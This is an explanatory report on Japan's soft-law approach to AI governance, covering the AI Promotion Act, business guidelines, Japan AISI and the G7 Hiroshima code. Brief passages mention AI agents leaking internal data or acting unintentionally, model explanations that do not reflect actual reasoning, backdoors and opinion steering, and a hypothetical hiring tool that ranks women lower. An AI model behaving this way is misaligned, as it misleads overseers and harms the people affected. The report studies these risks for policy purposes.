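# Japan's coexistence-oriented approach to AI governance and its international influence

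## What Japan's approach is and where it came from

Japan governs artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through guidance that companies may follow or ignore. Its ministries have worked this way since 2016, and its only statute devoted to AI, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, carries no penalties. This makes Japan a good place to study whether a country can secure safe AI through guidance and cooperation, and whether the result differs from what binding law secures. Japan is now planning some binding duties. On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI services to guard against cyberattacks and would add penalties to the Act, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

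Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and principles that no court or regulator can directly enforce. Hard law consists of statutes and regulations that create duties enforceable by orders, fines or courts. Japan uses both, as the Keio University scholar Yoshinaga (2025) points out in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*. One of her examples of soft law is a guideline for primary and secondary schools on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images). It explains the main concepts and the risks in a classroom, but a teacher does not break the law by disregarding it. Her example of hard law is the Road Traffic Act, which now allows "Level 4" cars, which drive themselves with no human ready to take over, but only under certain conditions. A company that runs one outside those conditions breaks the law.

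Hard law can loosen restrictions. The change to the Road Traffic Act permitted something new, and parliament has also amended the Copyright Act and the personal information law to make it easier to train AI models.

According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' 2026 white paper, Japan used soft law, in the form of guidelines suited to each field, because AI changes quickly and the government did not want to hold back innovation. An expert group at the economy ministry had reached much the same view in 2021, though Yoshinaga's account of its report includes the qualification "at least for the time being". Now that the AI Promotion Act is in force, the law firm One Asia Lawyers describes a two-layer structure in *日本の AI 法制* (2026), with a basic law on top and soft law underneath that fills in what companies should do.

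### Society 5.0

The policy began as a plan for economic renewal. On 22 January 2016 the Cabinet adopted the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, a five-year research strategy that introduced the name Society 5.0. The society Japan wants to build is numbered 5.0 because it would follow four earlier stages: hunting, agricultural, industrial and information society. The Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0* page defines it as a human-centred society that joins cyberspace and physical space closely enough to achieve economic growth and solve social problems together. In practice this means building a "digital twin", a working computer model, of each part of society, redesigning that part in the model, and then making the same changes in the real world.

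Germany, the United States and China already had programmes to put networked computing into manufacturing, but Japan's planners wanted to use it more widely. In the English text of the 2016 plan, the Cabinet Office lists 11 systems to develop first, including energy, transport, community care and the food chain as well as factories. Once connected, these systems would supply people with the goods and services they need, in the right amount and at the right time, whatever their age, sex, region or language. The planners also called for stronger security, because cyberattacks can do more damage when a country's networks are more closely tied to the physical world.

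### The Social Principles of 2019

Society 5.0 described a destination and had little on how people should behave on the way there. Work on that started in May 2018, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and ended in March 2019 with the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. A council of 25 people from universities, companies, research institutes and professional bodies wrote them. They declined to define AI strictly and applied the principles to "highly complex information systems in general". They began from three values (human dignity, diversity and inclusion, sustainability) and drew up seven principles, each with a problem in view:

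- Human-centric: AI must not infringe the rights that the constitution and international standards guarantee. The council feared that people would depend on AI too much, or use it to manipulate other people's decisions.
- Education and literacy: people who understand AI could pull away from people who do not. Schools should therefore teach everyone the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, and adults should have the chance to retrain.
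- Privacy: from data on a person's behaviour, an AI system can estimate political position, finances and tastes with great accuracy, so personal data needs more careful handling than before.
- Security: AI does not always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks. Society should study these risks and should not rely on one type of AI or a few.
- Fair competition: a country or company that holds most of the resources for AI could use that position to collect data unfairly, and wealth and influence could pool in a few hands.
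- Fairness, accountability and transparency: AI may disadvantage people because of their race, gender, age or beliefs. Those affected should get an explanation of when AI is in use, where its data came from and what makes its results reliable.
- Innovation: barriers between countries, industries and universities slow the technology down, and so do some existing rules. The government "must proceed with regulatory reforms to reduce impeding factors".

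The last of these is unusual beside the other six because it puts the removal of regulatory obstacles on the same list as privacy and non-discrimination. The council gave no rule for cases where removing an obstacle would conflict with either.

The seven principles are addressed to society at large, and especially to legislators and officials. The council asked developers and operators to write their own principles and keep to them, and it wanted countries to share the results in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework". Japan still prefers this approach, and the AI Guidelines for Business, which companies use today, are voluntary. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications traces the guidelines' ten principles back to the three values of 2019. Safety is now a separate principle.

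### What "coexistence" means

Writers on Japanese AI policy often describe its aim as coexistence between people and AI. The word has an official source in the 2016 plan, in which the government expected Society 5.0 to be a place where "humans and robots and/or artificial intelligence (AI) coexist" to improve daily life. The rest of that passage is about customised services for people with different needs and does not address the legal or moral standing of machines.

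Later texts use other verbs. The 2019 principles treat AI "as a tool" for doing more demanding and creative work, although the principle on innovation also refers to people who "evolve together with AI development". The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), the first national plan under the AI Promotion Act, aims to ensure that "people and AI can work together continuously", and gives one of its four policies the short title "Collaborate with AI". The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) keeps that title and repeats the first plan's phrase "a society where humans and AI collaborate". The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) sets the goal for people to "thrive alongside AI". These are all English translations, several of them provisional, so the difference between coexisting and collaborating probably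 doesn't deserve much emphasis.

The phrases all describe a division of work in which people stay answerable. That division has become harder to specify, because by 2026 officials no longer thought of AI as only a tool. The second plan describes AI as becoming something that can make and carry out decisions for an organisation. It mentions three possible arrangements. A human may take part directly in each task ("in the loop"), may design and monitor the process while the AI carries out the tasks ("on the loop"), or may keep the initiative and control AI as an instrument ("in the lead"). The plan does not choose among them. It commits the government to re-examine the 2019 principles in light of such systems and to keep looking for the right split between human and machine judgement.

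As policy, coexistence is a fairly practical idea about jobs, services and responsibility. Commentators have interpreted it more broadly. Yoshinaga links the approach to *wa*, the Japanese value of harmony, which she sees in both the government's dealings with industry and its diplomacy. Officials, however, cite a shortage of workers when they explain why Japan needs AI.

### An ageing workforce and a late start

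Japan's labour shortage is severe. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population has shrunk by about a fifth in 30 years, a loss of roughly 15 million people, according to July 2026 slides from the government's AI policy office (AI政策推進室, 2026). Over the same period, domestic business investment stayed flat and real wages per person rose by about 3%, compared with about 50% in the United States. The slides also cite an estimate from Mizuho Research & Technologies that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working hours by an average of 17.2%, equal to about 12 million workers. This is a forecast, and it is clearly useful to officials who want to promote AI. Still, it shows why a government in this position would see AI first as a way to fill the labour shortage and only then as a hazard.

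Japan has also been slow to adopt AI. In the first national plan, the Cabinet conceded that people did not yet actively use AI in daily life and work, and that investment trailed even some smaller economies. Seven months later, it added in the second plan that the gaps in use and private investment had widened by 2025. *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, presents the law as a direct response to this weakness and cites a 2024 Stanford University ranking that put Japan 12th in the world for private AI investment. A draft of the first plan set a target of getting 50% of the population to use AI, and eventually 80%, according to TRT World's *Japan unveils plan to boost AI use to 80 percent of population* (2025).

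Few of the companies at the frontier are Japanese, though Japan does have developers. NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions were among six companies that gave their views to a government working group on 11 November 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The other three were Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Jiji Press reported that the bill outlined later that month was apparently drafted with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Dependence on foreign suppliers worries the government for reasons beyond safety, and the second plan calls for Japan to avoid relying too heavily on any one country or company. This dependence also affects the choice between soft and hard law, because guidance that rests on long familiarity between ministries and domestic firms may have less influence on a developer in California.

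### Who makes the policy

The Cabinet Office drafts the national AI plans and coordinates the other ministries through the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister heads and which includes every minister. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (the communications ministry) wrote the early AI principles and manages cooperation with the foreign governments that support Japan's international work on AI. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (the economy ministry) promotes industrial innovation and turns principles into tools that companies can use. The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), a government-backed body, evaluates AI models and publishes safety guidance. In December 2025 the government planned to double the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

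Two bodies outside the ministries also matter. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party has an AI committee that feeds proposals to the government. In *AI White Paper 2.0*, written for that committee, the governance chapter is headed "From 'More or Less Regulation' to 'Designing Trust'". Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, represents large companies. The chair of its task force on AI principles, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, was vice-chair of the council that wrote the Social Principles.

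### Timeline, 2016 to November 2026

- 22 January 2016: the Cabinet adopts the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, which introduces Society 5.0.
- April 2016: Japan, as host of the G7 group of large democracies, proposes principles for AI development to fellow ministers.
- July 2017: the communications ministry publishes draft AI research and development guidelines for international discussion.
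- 29 March 2019: the government adopts the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI.
- August 2019: the communications ministry issues its AI Utilization Guidelines.
- 26 March 2021: the Cabinet restates Society 5.0 in the next science and technology plan, with more stress on resilience and well-being.
- July 2021: the economy ministry's expert group recommends relying mainly on soft law for the time being.
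- 2022: the economy ministry issues guidelines to help companies put AI principles into practice.
- May 2023: Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launches the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort to agree voluntary rules for advanced AI.
- December 2023: the G7 adopts the Hiroshima framework, which includes a code of conduct for developers.
- April 2024: the two ministries publish the AI Guidelines for Business.
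- May 2024: Japan launches the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group for supporting countries.
- 28 May 2025: parliament passes the AI Promotion Act.
- 4 June 2025: most of the Act takes effect.
- 1 September 2025: the remaining provisions, on the national plan and the AI Strategic Headquarters, take effect.
- 19 December 2025: the Headquarters adopts a guideline under the Act on the appropriate development and use of AI.
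- 23 December 2025: the Cabinet adopts the first AI Basic Plan.
- 31 March 2026: version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business appears, by One Asia Lawyers' account.
- 14 July 2026: the Cabinet adopts the second AI Basic Plan.
- 28 October 2026: a Cabinet Office working group begins to review the AI Promotion Act, 日本時事新聞 reported.
- 11 November 2026: the working group discusses a first draft of legal duties and hears from six companies.
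- 18 November 2026: the working group receives an outline of its conclusions.
- 24 November 2026: Jiji Press reports the start of a government panel's talks on liability, in *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026).
- 27 November 2026: a government panel outlines the bill to amend the AI Promotion Act.

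## How the guidelines and the AI Promotion Act work

Three documents set out most of what the government expects of companies that build or use AI in Japan: the AI Guidelines for Business, the AI Promotion Act, and a guideline that the prime minister's AI headquarters issued under the Act in December 2025. None of them carries a penalty. When officials force a company to change something, they use older laws, such as those on privacy, medicine or finance, or the terms of a contract.

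### Agile governance

The method behind all three is agile governance, in which government, companies and others fix the goals but keep reviewing and revising the rules and controls. A study group at the economy ministry worked it out in three reports, *Governance Innovation* (2020), *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* (2021) and *Agile Governance Update* (2022). The group worried that detailed rules for a fast-moving technology go out of date soon after a ministry writes them, and it proposed a cycle instead. A bank that screens loan applications with AI (an invented case) would go through it roughly as follows:

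1. Analyse conditions and risks. The bank works out who loses if the model makes mistakes, and what the law, its customers and the public expect. The government does the same for the whole field.
2. Set goals. Parliament and the ministries set broad aims, such as fair treatment of borrowers. The bank turns these into targets of its own, ideally after talking to the people affected.
3. Design controls. The bank does most of this, because it knows the system best. It decides what data goes in, when a member of staff must look at a refusal, and who answers for errors. Ministries, industry bodies and experts supply standards to work from.
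4. Operate. The bank runs the system, keeps records and tells outsiders enough for them to judge it.
5. Evaluate. The bank compares results with its targets, and customers, auditors and regulators can make their own comparison.
6. Revise. If the controls failed, the bank goes back to step 3. If the technology or public expectations have changed, it goes back to step 1, and the goals themselves may change. The government revises its laws and guidelines in the same way.

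In January 2022 the ministry issued governance guidelines that applied the cycle to AI inside companies. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, by ministry official 飯野 (2024), includes a timeline that lists them as one of the forerunners of the AI Guidelines for Business. Under the Cabinet Office's second AI Basic Plan, the government works the same way, in the spirit of a "perpetual beta". However, companies do most of the work in steps 3 to 5, and no general law requires them to finish the cycle or show anyone the results.

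### The AI Guidelines for Business

The communications and economy ministries published the guidelines in April 2024 to replace three older sets. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) notes that they are a "living document" that the ministries keep updating. The current version, 1.2, dates from 31 March 2026. Its main text covers the aims and what companies should do, and an annex covers how to do it.

How the guidelines apply to a company depends on which of three roles it has. An AI developer trains models, an AI provider builds a model into a product or service and supplies it to others, and an AI business user uses that product or service in its work. People who use AI in private life fall outside the guidelines. One company can have several roles, and version 1.2 settled some unclear cases, according to the two ministries' slides of March 2026. A company that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing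 one further) and sells the resulting system is both a developer and a provider, while one that only connects its product to someone else's model is a provider.

Ten principles apply to all three roles. Each company should put seven into practice itself: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The ministries expect companies to work with the rest of society on the other three: education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The guidelines also give each role its own tasks. For fairness, for example, a developer should look for bias in the training data and the model's algorithm. A provider should look for it in how the whole system fits together and in the data the system draws on, and a business user should look for it in the material it types or uploads.

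Under the guidelines, companies that deal with the most advanced AI systems should also follow the guiding principles of the Hiroshima AI Process, and developers of such systems should follow the 11 actions in its code of conduct. The ministries reproduce both in the guidelines, so the international code is part of the domestic guidance for Japanese developers.

To help companies apply the guidelines, the annex includes checklists, a hypothetical case covering all three roles, a comparison with foreign guidelines, and accounts of how companies such as NEC, Fujitsu and SoftBank organise their own controls. Version 1.2 added accounts from IBM and Amazon Web Services. Companies fill in the checklists for their own use and do not have to send them to anyone.

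Most additions in version 1.2 concern AI agents and "physical AI", such as robots. The ministries define AI agents as systems that sense their environment and act autonomously towards a goal. An agent may do things nobody intended, or send internal data to an outside system it has connected to. The ministries therefore want providers to build in a point where a human decides, and to give agents only the permissions they need. They also warn developers that the reasons a language model gives for a decision are plausible text rather than a description of how it decided.

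In a smaller change, the ministries moved "discriminatory output" from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones. They reasoned that technology alone cannot determine whether an output is discriminatory, because that takes a legal and ethical judgement. They also prepared a short handbook and a simple chatbot for newcomers, since the guidelines had grown long enough to put off small firms and local governments.

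The ministries aim to publish the next version of the guidelines in late March 2027. A group of nine, chaired by Hiroshi Nakagawa, an emeritus professor at the University of Tokyo, has been revising ten pages of the annex that list AI risks under more than 20 headings. Its members include people from SoftBank, Rakuten and Tokio Marine. The group met three times between August and October 2026, moving from a list of risks to a scheme for classifying them, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). Under the group's own rules, meetings and papers should in principle be public, but its officials withheld their papers all three times and published minutes that do not record what any member said. Agile governance relies on outsiders being able to take part in revisions, so this process is a poor example of it.

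### The AI Promotion Act, article by article

The Act has 28 articles, and most of them give work to the government. In the English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), they run as follows:

- Articles 1 and 2 state the purpose, which is to improve people's lives and the economy, and define AI as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement. The definition sets no threshold of size or risk.
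- Article 3 contains the principles. Japan should keep the ability to develop AI, make its AI industries more competitive, support AI from basic research through to daily use, and take a leading role in international cooperation. One paragraph deals with harm. Because improper use could assist crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright, the government must ensure transparency and take "other necessary measures".
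- Articles 4 to 10 divide responsibilities among national government, local governments, research institutes, businesses and citizens.
- Articles 11 to 17 list what the state will do: fund research, share computing facilities and data, write a guideline on appropriate use (Article 13), train people, educate the public, investigate (Article 16) and help to write international norms.
- Article 18 requires a national plan.
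- Articles 19 to 28 set up the AI Strategic Headquarters, with the Chief Cabinet Secretary and the minister for AI strategy as the prime minister's deputies. It can request documents from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It can also ask private companies to cooperate, but only where it finds this "particularly necessary".
- A supplementary provision tells the government to review how the Act is working, in light of foreign policy and social change, and to act on what it finds. It sets no deadline.

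Article 7 is in substance the only article addressed to companies, as One Asia Lawyers point out. It says that every business that develops, provides or uses AI should try to use AI actively and "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. FPF mistakenly describes this as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", a type of clause common in Japanese law that asks only for effort. That softer wording applies to research institutes and citizens. The difference is small in practice because the Act attaches no consequence to a refusal. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* calls the obligation limited.

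How much a business has to do under Article 7 depends on what the government asks for, and the main request so far is a guideline issued under Article 13. The Cabinet Office took public comments on a draft from 5 to 11 December 2025 (*人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針（案）に関する御意見の募集について*, 2025). Ministers adopted the final text on 19 December as the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025).

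The guideline has ten elements that nearly match the ten principles for business, but it also addresses citizens and public bodies. Ministers chose not to give "a single definition or standard of appropriateness" and left each organisation to decide what suits its size, its role and the risk. Some of the requests to companies are specific. The guideline asks them to show the websites or other material an AI answer relies on, and to have a plan for keeping services going after a system failure. When someone asks what data a company used for training, it should respond as far as it can, and if the answer is a trade secret, it should still discuss the matter sincerely.

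The guideline covers overseas companies, and other ministries must bring their own AI guidelines into line with it. It reaches companies through trade bodies. In March 2026, the health ministry (MHLW) asked the Japan Hospital Association to pass it on to members (*「人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針」の周知について（依頼）*, 2026).

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to an enforcement power. It directs the government to collect information on AI trends and analyse cases in which improper development or use of AI has infringed people's rights. Based on this work, the government gives guidance, advice and information to businesses and others, or takes "other necessary measures". The article does not allow the government to enter an office, demand a document or order a company to withdraw a product.

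### When a company refuses

If a company ignores advice under Article 16, the government cannot fine it, but can repeat the advice, ask another ministry to act under its own laws, or ask parliament for new powers. According to Jiji Press, a bill that a government panel outlined in November 2026 would add penalties to the Act for providers of advanced AI services.

The Act's text gives the government no power to "name and shame" a company, though commentators often say it can. FPF presents this as one of the Act's two means of enforcement, but credits the idea to Japanese news reports that the government would "likely" have such authority. At most, officials might rely on the closing words of Article 16, "other necessary measures", or on the government's general freedom to publish what it has found.

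Under Article 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act, compliance with official guidance is voluntary, and officials must not treat anyone unfavourably for declining to follow it. Publishing a warning so that the public can protect itself is probably compatible with that rule, but it is much harder to defend publishing a company's name as a punishment for disobedience. Parliament can give ministers the power to name companies by statute, as it has done in employment law.

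Companies may still fear for their reputation whether or not a naming power exists, and FPF thinks this fear could strongly deter them. The Act's wording cannot confirm or refute this, because it is a claim about how companies behave.

### The AI Basic Plan

The national plan under Article 18 binds ministries and places few direct demands on companies. The AI Strategic Headquarters drafts the plan and the Cabinet adopts it. Each item lists the responsible ministries and usually marks one as the lead. The Cabinet intends to revise the plan about once a year.

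The second plan came less than seven months after the first. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) links the revision to rapid technical change, including the launch of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. These changes probably explain the plan's emphasis on cyberattacks better than its timing, because Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had already told ministers in December 2025 to produce a fuller plan by the following summer, with investment targets and a programme of institutional reform.

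In the second plan, the government promised to run Article 16 inquiries "in a more agile manner" and keep the AI Promotion Act under continuous review. It also promised to gather reports of AI incidents at the AI Strategic Headquarters and use them to prompt ministries to check their own rules. It will write rules for AI agents in public offices, offer more advice to people harmed by AI, and use advanced AI to look for weaknesses in important government systems. The plan sorts the government's responses into institutional ones (laws and guidelines), technical ones (controls built into the AI) and organisational ones (management and training). This amounts to the government doing its share of steps 1 and 6 in the cycle of agile governance.

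### Where the binding force comes from

Much of the binding law that applies to AI in Japan does not mention AI. A company that breaks one of the laws below faces the same legal consequences whether the mistake came from a person or an AI model.

| Field | Law | What the state or a victim can do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Act on the Protection of Personal Information | A commission can investigate, recommend and then order. Ignoring an order is a crime, with fines of up to ¥100 million for a company. |
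| Medical devices | Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act | Software that diagnoses or treats patients can count as a device and need approval or certification before sale. The health ministry can stop sales. |
| Product safety | Consumer Product Safety Act; Product Liability Act | Ministers can order a recall of dangerous consumer goods. A victim can claim damages for a defect without proving negligence. |
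| Finance | Banking Act and others | The Financial Services Agency can inspect a bank, order it to improve, or suspend its business. |

Existing laws cover AI harms unevenly. The Product Liability Act applies to physical goods, so it covers a robot whose AI fails but not the same software sold on its own. Privacy law governs how companies handle personal data and mostly doesn't address models that give dangerous advice.

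Parliament can also strengthen these laws without labelling the changes as AI regulation. A privacy bill would let companies share personal data without consent for AI development that counts as producing statistics, and would impose surcharges on companies that break the conditions. In June 2026, the draft of the second plan still treated the bill as pending. The business association JANE (2026) quoted that passage and complained that companies could not yet tell which cases would lead to a surcharge.

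The government can also make guidance binding through procurement. Under its guideline for buying and using generative AI, in place since May 2025, each ministry appoints a chief AI officer. The guideline includes one check sheet for procurement and another for contracts, and in March 2026 officials proposed revising both and widening the range of AI they cover. Once a ministry writes a check-sheet item into a contract, the supplier has to deliver it. The state is a large enough customer for this to matter, with about 180,000 government employees using its in-house AI service, GENAI.

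Subsidies work similarly. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie give the example of the agriculture ministry's guidelines on AI and data contracts, which are meant to protect farmers' know-how. When a farmer buys smart equipment with a government subsidy, the service contract has to comply with the guidelines. The lawyers suggest that "semi-hard law" might be a better name for guidance like this. The label fits guidance tied to a contract or a grant, but a company that sells only to private customers without subsidies doesn't face this pressure.

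### Japan AISI

In February 2024, the government gave Japan AISI the job of assessing whether AI systems are safe. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research bodies take part in the institute, and its office is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, according to its overview, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo. The AI Promotion Act does not mention the institute and gives it no power to inspect models, so it depends on developers' cooperation. In October 2025, the institute signed an agreement with Anthropic to share methods for evaluating models.

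The institute has published a good deal for its size. *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), its annual report, lists among other things:

- a guide to what to check when evaluating an AI system's safety, and another to red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses (both updated in March 2025)
- a free evaluation tool with open source code and test data (September 2025)
- a guidebook on data quality (December 2025)
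- an approach to handling AI incidents (January 2026)

Japan's AI Safety Institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time, while its British counterpart had about 200. Its supplementary budget funding rose from ¥380 million in fiscal 2024 to ¥8.8 billion in fiscal 2025. The prime minister wants a staff of 200, but the roadmap in the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) provides for only 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

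In that document, from April 2026, the Cabinet Office concluded that the institute lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself. The institute had published a test tool that NEC and others built under contract, and had supplied other countries with data that a national research institute had prepared. It was not checking models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to steer users' opinions. Because it lacked staff and money, it had ended up producing only guides for companies. The economy ministry (METI) reached a similar view in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). Officials had an interest in arguing for a bigger budget, but their account is consistent with the staff numbers. In its first two years, Japan's system of voluntary checks therefore had very little capacity to find out independently whether companies' own checks were any good.

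### A worked example: a hiring tool that discriminates

Suppose a firm in Osaka fine-tunes an openly available model on ten years of employers' hiring decisions and sells it as a tool that ranks job applications. The tool ranks women below men with the same qualifications.

The firm is a developer under the AI Guidelines for Business while it builds the tool, and it also becomes a provider when it supplies the tool to others. It should check the training data and the algorithm for bias, and it could run Japan AISI's free evaluation tool. No law requires these steps, but privacy law does apply, because the old applications are personal data. The firm needs a lawful basis for obtaining and using them, and it generally needs the applicant's consent for some details, such as medical history. In 2019 the privacy commission issued formal recommendations to Recruit Career, which had sold employers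 predictions of how likely individual students were to turn down a job offer.

The guideline under Article 13 sets out in some detail what a provider should do when selling an AI tool, including warning customers against uses that could lead to unfair discrimination in hiring and giving them somewhere to send complaints. These steps are also voluntary, but a customer can make them binding by writing them into the contract, and could then sue the provider if the tool did not perform as promised.

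Binding law on discrimination applies once an employer uses the tool. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act requires employers to give women and men equal opportunities in recruitment. The labour minister can demand a report from the employer, recommend a change, and publish the employer's name if it ignores the recommendation. The AI Promotion Act has no such express naming power. However, the power covers only the employer, not the firm that made the tool.

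Japanese employment discrimination law also has gaps that matter for AI. A hiring model that isn't given applicants' sex may still score women lower for something correlated with it, such as a career break. The equal opportunity law covers this kind of indirect discrimination only for a short list of practices, which includes height requirements but not career breaks. The Labour Standards Act forbids discrimination by nationality or creed in working conditions, but the Supreme Court held in 1973 that this does not restrict the decision to hire.

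Once the bias becomes public, the government could open an inquiry under Article 16. The Cabinet Office's April 2026 paper lists discriminatory treatment in hiring as a subject on which Japan AISI should give technical help. Officials could analyse the case, advise the firm to retrain the model and warn other employers. The firm "must cooperate" under Article 7, but nothing in the Act stops it from continuing to sell the tool unchanged. The labour ministry could still put pressure on the employers who buy it, which may well hurt the firm more than the advice.

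A rejected applicant can sue the employer or the firm for damages under the Civil Code. She would normally have to prove fault, since the Product Liability Act does not cover software on its own. A court might use the AI Guidelines for Business to decide what a careful company would have done, which would give the guidelines some legal weight. But she would first have to find out that software had ranked her application, and the guidance on telling her is voluntary.

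## How the Hiroshima AI Process works

The Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched as G7 president in 2023, is the international part of Japan's AI policy. Its main product is the Hiroshima code, the list of 11 actions that Japan's ministries reproduce in the AI Guidelines for Business. Since 2025, organisations have been able to publish how they carry out the code by answering a questionnaire called the reporting framework. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that studies and coordinates policy, runs the questionnaire for the G7.

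### From the summit to the first questionnaire

G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's public release. In their communiqué of 20 May, they told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process and discuss generative AI before the end of the year. They suggested governance, copyright, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use as topics. Japan's communications ministry excerpts the communiqué in a June 2026 handbook for companies.

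Five months later, on 30 October, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed two documents: a set of 11 guiding principles, and the code, which turns the same 11 points into more detailed actions. On 1 December, digital ministers endorsed a wider package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework, and the leaders followed the same month. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call it the first policy package on AI that the G7's leaders had agreed. It has four parts:

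- an analysis of the risks and opportunities of generative AI
- guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, including those who only use it
- the code of conduct for developers
- joint projects on tools and good practice for responsible AI

The G7 promised in the code to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms", but developing them took longer than writing the code. Ministers returned to the promise in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency, and a G7 working group then asked the OECD to design a way for organisations to report. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries, not including Italy or France, tested a draft between 9 July and 6 September. They ranged from global technology companies to universities and firms that specialise in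 AI auditing.

The OECD spent the rest of the year building an online form and comparing the draft with existing reporting schemes to avoid asking companies for the same information twice. The questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline of 15 April. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 developers that had committed to taking part, seven of them Japanese.

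### The 11 actions

The G7's eight-page *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers "the most advanced AI systems", including generative ones. The G7 set no threshold of computing power or ability for what counts as advanced, so developers decide for themselves whether the code applies to them. Under the code, developers should put more effort into the actions it lists where the risk is greater.

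1. Test for risks and reduce them. Developers should do this throughout development, and especially before release, with tests at "several checkpoints". They should combine their own tests with independent outside ones, and keep records of their data and decisions. The G7 lists seven kinds of risk to look for, including help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and an event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city. The list is fairly precise. The standard is not, since systems only have to avoid "unreasonable risks".
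2. Watch for problems after release. Developers should monitor for weaknesses, incidents and misuse, and act on what they find. The G7 encourages them to "consider" rewarding outsiders who report flaws. It gives no time limit for fixing one.
3. Publish what the system can and cannot do. For every "significant" new release, a public report should cover matters such as safety evaluations, limits on performance, effects on society and the results of red teaming. This is one of the most concrete actions, because anyone can see whether a report exists. But the G7 does not define a significant release, and it offers the contents only as examples.
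4. Share information about dangers. Before and after release, developers should tell other developers, governments, researchers and civil society about such things as dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The wording is loose. Developers should "work towards" sharing, and the G7 names no office to receive the information.
5. Set internal rules for managing risk, and disclose them. These should cover the system's whole life "where feasible", and staff should know their duties under them. Developers should also disclose how they treat personal data, including what users type. The G7 specifies which policies to have but not how strict they should be.
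6. Keep the system secure. This applies from development onwards, and includes protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. Developers should limit access to the weights, review their security regularly and have a programme to detect insider threats. These are specific requests, though "appropriately secure" leaves open whether the defences should stop a lone criminal or a foreign intelligence service.
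7. Mark AI-generated content. Once a system is in use, people should be able to recognise its output through a watermark or something similar. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Developers only have to do this "where technically feasible", which is a large exception for text, since rewriting a passage can remove its watermark.
8. Give priority to safety research. The G7 ties this to no stage of development and suggests no sum or share of the budget.
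9. Give priority to AI for the world's biggest problems, such as climate change, health and education. This also has no particular stage. Almost any large developer could point to a project that fits.
10. Help to write international technical standards and, where appropriate, use them. This is continuing work, covering testing, security and watermarks among other things, and the G7 only encourages it.
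11. Take care with data. Most of this work comes before and during training. Developers should manage data quality to limit bias, and protect personal data and copyright. The G7 encourages "appropriate" measures and adds that organisations should obey the law, which they have to do anyway.

The verbs roughly indicate how much the G7 expected. Organisations "commit" to pay attention to the listed risks, work with others to reduce them and invest in safety research. They "should" test their systems and publish reports. For standards and data, the G7 mostly used "encouraged". Its strongest sentence, which comes before the list, calls some AI "not acceptable", including systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. The G7 did not explain how to tell when a risk is substantial.

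### What the code leaves out

Suppose a developer finds before launch that its model can help an untrained person plan a cyberattack on a water plant. Under Action 1, the developer should reduce the risk and record what it did. But the code sets no threshold, such as a test score or success rate, above which the developer should hold the model back. If the developer judges the remaining risk reasonable, it can release the model and still consider itself in line with the code.

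If someone then uses the model in a real attack, the developer should share information with the authorities "as appropriate" under Action 4, but the code sets no deadline. Action 1 includes independent testing, but the developer chooses the testers, and no outside inspector checks whether it carried out the other ten actions. The G7 could not fine a developer that ignored all 11 actions or stop it from selling the model, so any penalty would have to come from national law.

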